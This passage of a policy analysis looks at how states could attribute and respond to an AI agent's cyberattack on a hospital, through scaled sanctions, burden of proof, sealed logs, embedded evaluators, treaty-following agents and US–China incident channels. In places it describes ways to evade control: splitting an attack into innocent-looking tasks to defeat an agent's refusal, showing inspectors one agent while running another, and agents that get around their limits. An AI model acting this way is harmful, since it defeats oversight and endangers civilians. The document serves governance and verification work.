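The pass mark rises with the probability that the system's most civilian-looking target really is civilian. For a hospital it is 0.98, and even Nayak and colleagues' hypothetical well-governed system scores only 0.91. State A could therefore never rebut the presumption, which brings the rule close to full answerability. Nayak and colleagues say the weights and scores are illustrative, so the exact numbers matter less than the direction.

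The rule also has a gap because it covers harm "within the parameters" of the authorisation. State A would say that its agent exceeded those parameters, and a lawyer could argue that the rule therefore doesn't apply. State A would then have nothing to prove. A better draft would cover any harm done by a system that the state had deployed.

The main objection to presuming that a violation was deliberate is that honest governments also have secrets. In the worked example, the analysts expected 40 per cent of honest governments to refuse to share their logs. Fewer would refuse if refusal carried a penalty of 10, but some would still prefer the sanctions to revealing where else their agents were working.

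Open records can also mislead the victim after an invited accident, because there was no order to record. The rule would have to cover permission records and earlier tests as well as orders.

### Scaling the response to the probability

A victim that is 60 per cent sure could impose 60 per cent of the response to a decision and 40 per cent of the response to an accident, which comes to 6.4. This deters state A better than waiting for near-certainty. A government that punishes only when it is 75 per cent sure would impose only 1 if it were 60 per cent sure, leaving state A ahead by 2. With a scaled response, state A gains from attacking only if it expects the victim's estimate to fall below 22 per cent.

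This policy can also account for invited accidents. In the earlier example of a unit that had stopped requiring human approval, the analysts put the probability of a genuine accident at 14 per cent, an invited one at 65 and a disguised decision at 22, after rounding. If the response to an invited accident is 7, the scaled response is about 6.8. If the victim instead treats every crossing without an order as an ordinary accident, the scaled response is just under 3, which is less than state A gained.

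The objection to scaling is that it almost always gives the wrong penalty in the individual case. An innocent state A receives a penalty of 6.4 instead of 1, while a guilty one receives a lighter one for hiding its tracks. Ministers would also struggle to defend the policy in public, because if they announced that they were 60 per cent sure, people would ask why they were punishing a state that may have done nothing on purpose.

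Different governments would also reach different figures. In the worked example, changing only the starting odds gave results from 23 to 86 per cent, which would mean scaled responses from about 3.1 to 8.7. Allies who wanted to impose sanctions together would first have to agree on the starting odds, and governments friendly to state A would have good reason to choose low ones.

### Accepting the accident and asking for repair

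The victim could instead take state A at its word and ask it to list the machines its agent had altered, pay for the repairs and the patients' care, and withdraw its other agents from hospital networks. Unlike sanctions, the list could save lives if it came within hours. This policy makes most sense after a first incident, when state A is an ally, or when the alternative is a fight with a nuclear power.

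A state can accept compensation for an injury without accepting the other state's explanation of it. After the United States bombed its Belgrade embassy in 1999, China rejected the explanation that the bombing was a mistake but accepted 4.5 million dollars for the families of the dead and the injured, and 28 million for the building.

The objection is that every other government learns that the excuse works. State A has made a profit of 2 at a cost of 1, and the next government can expect the same. The victim can reduce the profit by asking for more than repair. For example, it can require state A to withdraw its agents from all civilian networks in the victim's country and let inspectors confirm it. If that costs state A more than 3, the attack is no longer profitable, and nobody has had to accuse state A of lying.

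A victim that is still undecided can ask for repair on the first day without accepting state A's account, because repair is due whatever the cause. Deciding how much to add to that request is harder.

### Who has to prove what

In an international court, the party that alleges a fact normally has to prove it. The victim would have to prove that the agent was state A's and that it did the damage, but state A admits both. The burden of proof on whether anyone gave the order depends on the rule. If the rule forbids only intentional attacks, the victim must prove intent. If state A pleads force majeure, it must prove that the event was beyond its control. If the rule is objective, as Buchan argues the ban on force is, neither side has to prove what officials intended.

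Proving intent is hardest when the other state holds the evidence. The International Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in the *Corfu Channel* case, which concerned mines off Albania that killed more than 40 British sailors in 1946. Britain could not search Albania's files or question its coastguards.

The court ruled in 1949 that Albania's control of its waters did not by itself make it responsible or shift the burden of proof. But because a victim in Britain's position often can't obtain direct proof, the court allowed such a victim "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", provided the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt. Albania had watched the channel closely and demanded that foreign ships ask permission to pass, and experts who visited the coast concluded that lookouts would have noticed anyone laying mines. The court inferred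 that Albania must have known about the minelaying.

Britain had also alleged that two Yugoslav warships laid the mines with Albania's connivance. The court found the evidence too weak for such a serious charge. In its 2007 judgment on Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, the court said that charges of exceptional gravity need evidence that is "fully conclusive".

As with Albania and its coast, only state A can see what happened on its servers. The victim could point to the public incidents of 2026, leaked test results and the date on which the unit dropped human approval, and ask a court to infer that the unit knew the risk. Proving that an officer picked the hospital would be more like proving the charge about the Yugoslav ships. The victim therefore has a better chance of proving that state A knowingly ran a risk than that it disguised its own decision. A 60 per cent likelihood would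 probably not be enough to prove either claim.

The court has also been reluctant to hold secrecy against a state. In the *Corfu Channel* case, Britain refused to produce its naval orders on grounds of secrecy, and the court said it could not draw conclusions from the refusal. In the genocide case, Bosnia asked the court to demand uncensored versions of Serbian military council records. The court declined, noting that Bosnia had plenty of other evidence. A victim that wants a refusal to count against state A should therefore get state A to agree to that in a treaty beforehand.

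Ministers can expel diplomats or end a research agreement without proving anything, because those steps are lawful whether or not state A did wrong. Countermeasures would be unlawful if state A had done no wrong, and a government that takes them by mistake is responsible for its own breach. Where state A's breach depends on intent, inconclusive evidence is a reason to start with the steps that need no proof.

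### Sealed records of human control

States could make later disputes easier to resolve by agreeing on what evidence to keep. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed this to check compliance with a ban on autonomous weapons. Each state would keep a record showing that a person had controlled each attack by a remotely operated weapon. It would seal the record so that an international body could later tell whether anyone had changed it.

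A seal can do this without revealing the record. The unit runs its log through a public program that calculates a hash, a short string of characters that depends on everything in the file. The widely used SHA-256 program always produces 64 characters. Changing one comma in the log produces a very different string, and nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct the log from the string or to write a different log with the same string.

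The unit sends only the string to the international body, which learns nothing about the log. If a hospital's systems go down and inspectors obtain the log months later, they run the same program on it. If their string differs from the deposited one, someone has changed the file. Before running the program, the unit adds a long random number to the file and reveals that number only to the inspectors. Otherwise, an outsider might guess the contents of a short log and test each guess against the string.

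The unit needn't reveal a whole day's log either. It can hash each entry separately, then keep hashing the results in pairs until a single string remains to deposit. If the day had 1,024 entries, the unit could prove that any one of them was in the sealed log by showing that entry and ten hashes. Inspectors could read the entries from the hour of the attack without learning which other networks the unit had entered. An honest government would then have less reason to keep its records closed.

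A seal shows only that nobody has changed the log since the unit deposited the string. If the unit deposits a string every hour, a forger has up to an hour to write a false entry, so equipment that deposits one automatically every minute would be better. A unit could also deposit strings for two versions of the log and later reveal the more convenient one, so the international body would have to accept only one deposit from each system for each period.

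A sealed record cannot capture an order given outside the system. An officer can tell an operator in a corridor which hospital he wants disabled, and the operator can then type only an instruction to map it. Suppose officers who know about the recording leave an order in it only one time in ten. Inspectors would then find no order in 90 per cent of disguised decisions and in all accidents, so finding none would lower the analysts' probability of a disguised decision only from 60 per cent to 57. Finding an order would nearly settle the question. After an invited accident there would be no order to find, but the record would still show who loosened the limits and when.

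A missing order matters more if states have promised not to attack without one. Gubrud and Altmann wanted the records to prove that a person *had* decided to attack, so an attack with no human decision on record would itself be a violation. State A could not use "nobody ordered it" as an excuse, because it would be admitting that it broke the promise.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping made a similar promise on 19 November 2026. According to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), they agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Bessent did not say what counts as major or describe any records that would let either side check compliance. State A would also argue that mapping a network was not a military operation. No treaty yet requires the kind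 of records Gubrud and Altmann proposed.

### Evaluators inside developers

METR's visit to OpenAI began after the Hugging Face attack, and its terms excluded most of what people at OpenAI had known beforehand. An outside evaluator already working inside the developer could see the warnings as they arrived. In the example of the commander who stopped requiring approval, the evaluator could have kept a copy of the March test report and noted who opened it, so the unit couldn't later claim that nobody had known the agent's failure rate.

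Such an evaluator is most useful against invited accidents. An officer who wanted a hospital attacked could still avoid saying so in front of the evaluator. The evaluator also depends on the host for access and perhaps for future invitations, and METR admitted that this dependence had affected some of its drafting.

Some developers have begun to admit outside evaluators, but no armed force is publicly known to have placed foreign evaluators in a cyber unit, and it would be especially unlikely to admit a rival's inspectors. An evaluator at the company that supplies the unit's model is more plausible. That person could tell the victim whether the model had shut down networks for other customers, without seeing anything the unit had done.

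### Agents that refuse to break treaties

*Treaty-Following AI*, from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes building the promise into the agent, which would follow its operators' instructions unless doing so would violate a particular treaty. If a treaty protected hospitals, state A's agent would refuse an order to disable one.

States could then make commitments about their agents that didn't depend only on each commander's good faith. The proposal would also update how the law of state responsibility is read, so that an agent's acts count as those of the state that deployed it. It rejects legal personality for AI agents as unnecessary and possibly harmful. State A would be responsible for what happened to the hospital even if its agent had misread the treaty.

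An officer could get round the agent's refusal by dividing the attack on a hospital into innocent-looking tasks, so that no single agent recognised it. The operators in the GTG-1002 campaign divided their attack in a similar way. State A could also show inspectors a treaty-following agent and use a different one that night. *Treaty-Following AI* acknowledges that monitoring compliance could expose sensitive information, that states or agents might exploit loopholes, and that technical, legal and political hurdles remain. No state is known to have adopted the proposal.

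If inspectors could confirm which agent ran, the design would make it harder for a state to carry out a deliberate violation and blame the AI. Genuine accidents would still be possible, because an agent that gets around its other limits might get around this one too.

### Warning each other about accidents

Governments have more experience with agreements to talk to each other. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre apply that experience to military AI in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper for the American think tank CNAS. They recommend confidence-building measures, which are steps states take to build trust and prevent unintended wars, usually through openness, notification and monitoring. Their concerns include systems that work as designed but do something their commander would not have wanted.

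Horowitz and Scharre suggest an agreement for autonomous systems similar to the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, their main naval precedent. American and Soviet warships had been manoeuvring dangerously close to each other, and the two governments agreed on rules for their ships and aircraft. The navies also exchanged information about collisions and other incidents and met every year to review them. Horowitz and Scharre also suggest marking autonomous systems and declaring some areas off limits to them.

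An agreed list of off-limits networks would help the victim in the hospital case. State A would break the agreement as soon as its agent entered the hospital's network, whether to map it or to destroy it, so the victim wouldn't have to prove intent to show a violation.

Nuclear agreements are an even closer precedent. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war. The Soviet Union was slow to tell its neighbours about the radiation from the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, and within five months of the disaster states adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. The convention requires warnings about accidents at civilian and military reactors but leaves notification of weapons accidents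 voluntary. Governments negotiating about AI agents may want the same exception for their most secret systems, which would exempt the unit that attacked the hospital.

### The US–China incident channel

American and Chinese officials discussed an emergency channel for AI in California in 2023. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that follow-up talks in Switzerland in 2024 went badly. The Chinese delegation treated American concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. In May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments, officials explored reviving the idea of an emergency channel.

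The United States and China announced an incident channel in late September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews, quotes both versions. The White House described a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", using Trump's preferred term, super intelligence, while the Chinese State Council described a channel for "AI incidents". Neither text defined an incident. Bessent said on 10 November that the wider dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

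EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that, a week later, public statements still didn't say who would staff the channel, what either side would have to report or what should happen after an alert. The Chinese commentary account 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian) had listed almost the same gaps in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, after talking to people involved on the Chinese side. It wanted the November talks to settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what should happen to a government that failed to report.

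VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes specialists on what the channel might cover. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that an agent's unauthorised access to websites in the other country could trigger a warning. He added that both governments would first need to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, since Washington can't warn Beijing about an incident that a company hasn't reported. He thought the channel's survival in a tense period would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

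The Shenzhen summit on 19 November produced a pledge of greater cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Taiwan's United Daily News reported on 21 November, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), that the next round of the AI dialogue would be on the 27th.

The two armed forces are negotiating separately about crisis communication. Info7's *Estados Unidos y China negocian pacto ante crisis militares* reports that their officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November but had announced no signing and published no procedures by the middle of the month. An attack by a cyber unit might belong in either channel, so the two governments would need to decide which one to use before an incident.

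Neither channel could verify what a caller said. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, called the AI hotline "a step in the right direction". But he thought it unclear how, if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure, either government would assure the other that a deliberate attack was not under way. State A could use the line to report a genuine accident or to falsely claim one.

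An early call would still be useful. The hospital's technicians could start on the right machines, and state A would have to commit itself to an account before it knew what evidence the victim held. A lie told in the first hour is easier to catch than one that officials have had a month to fit to the published facts. But a call is only possible if the other government answers. After an American fighter shot down the Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China declined.
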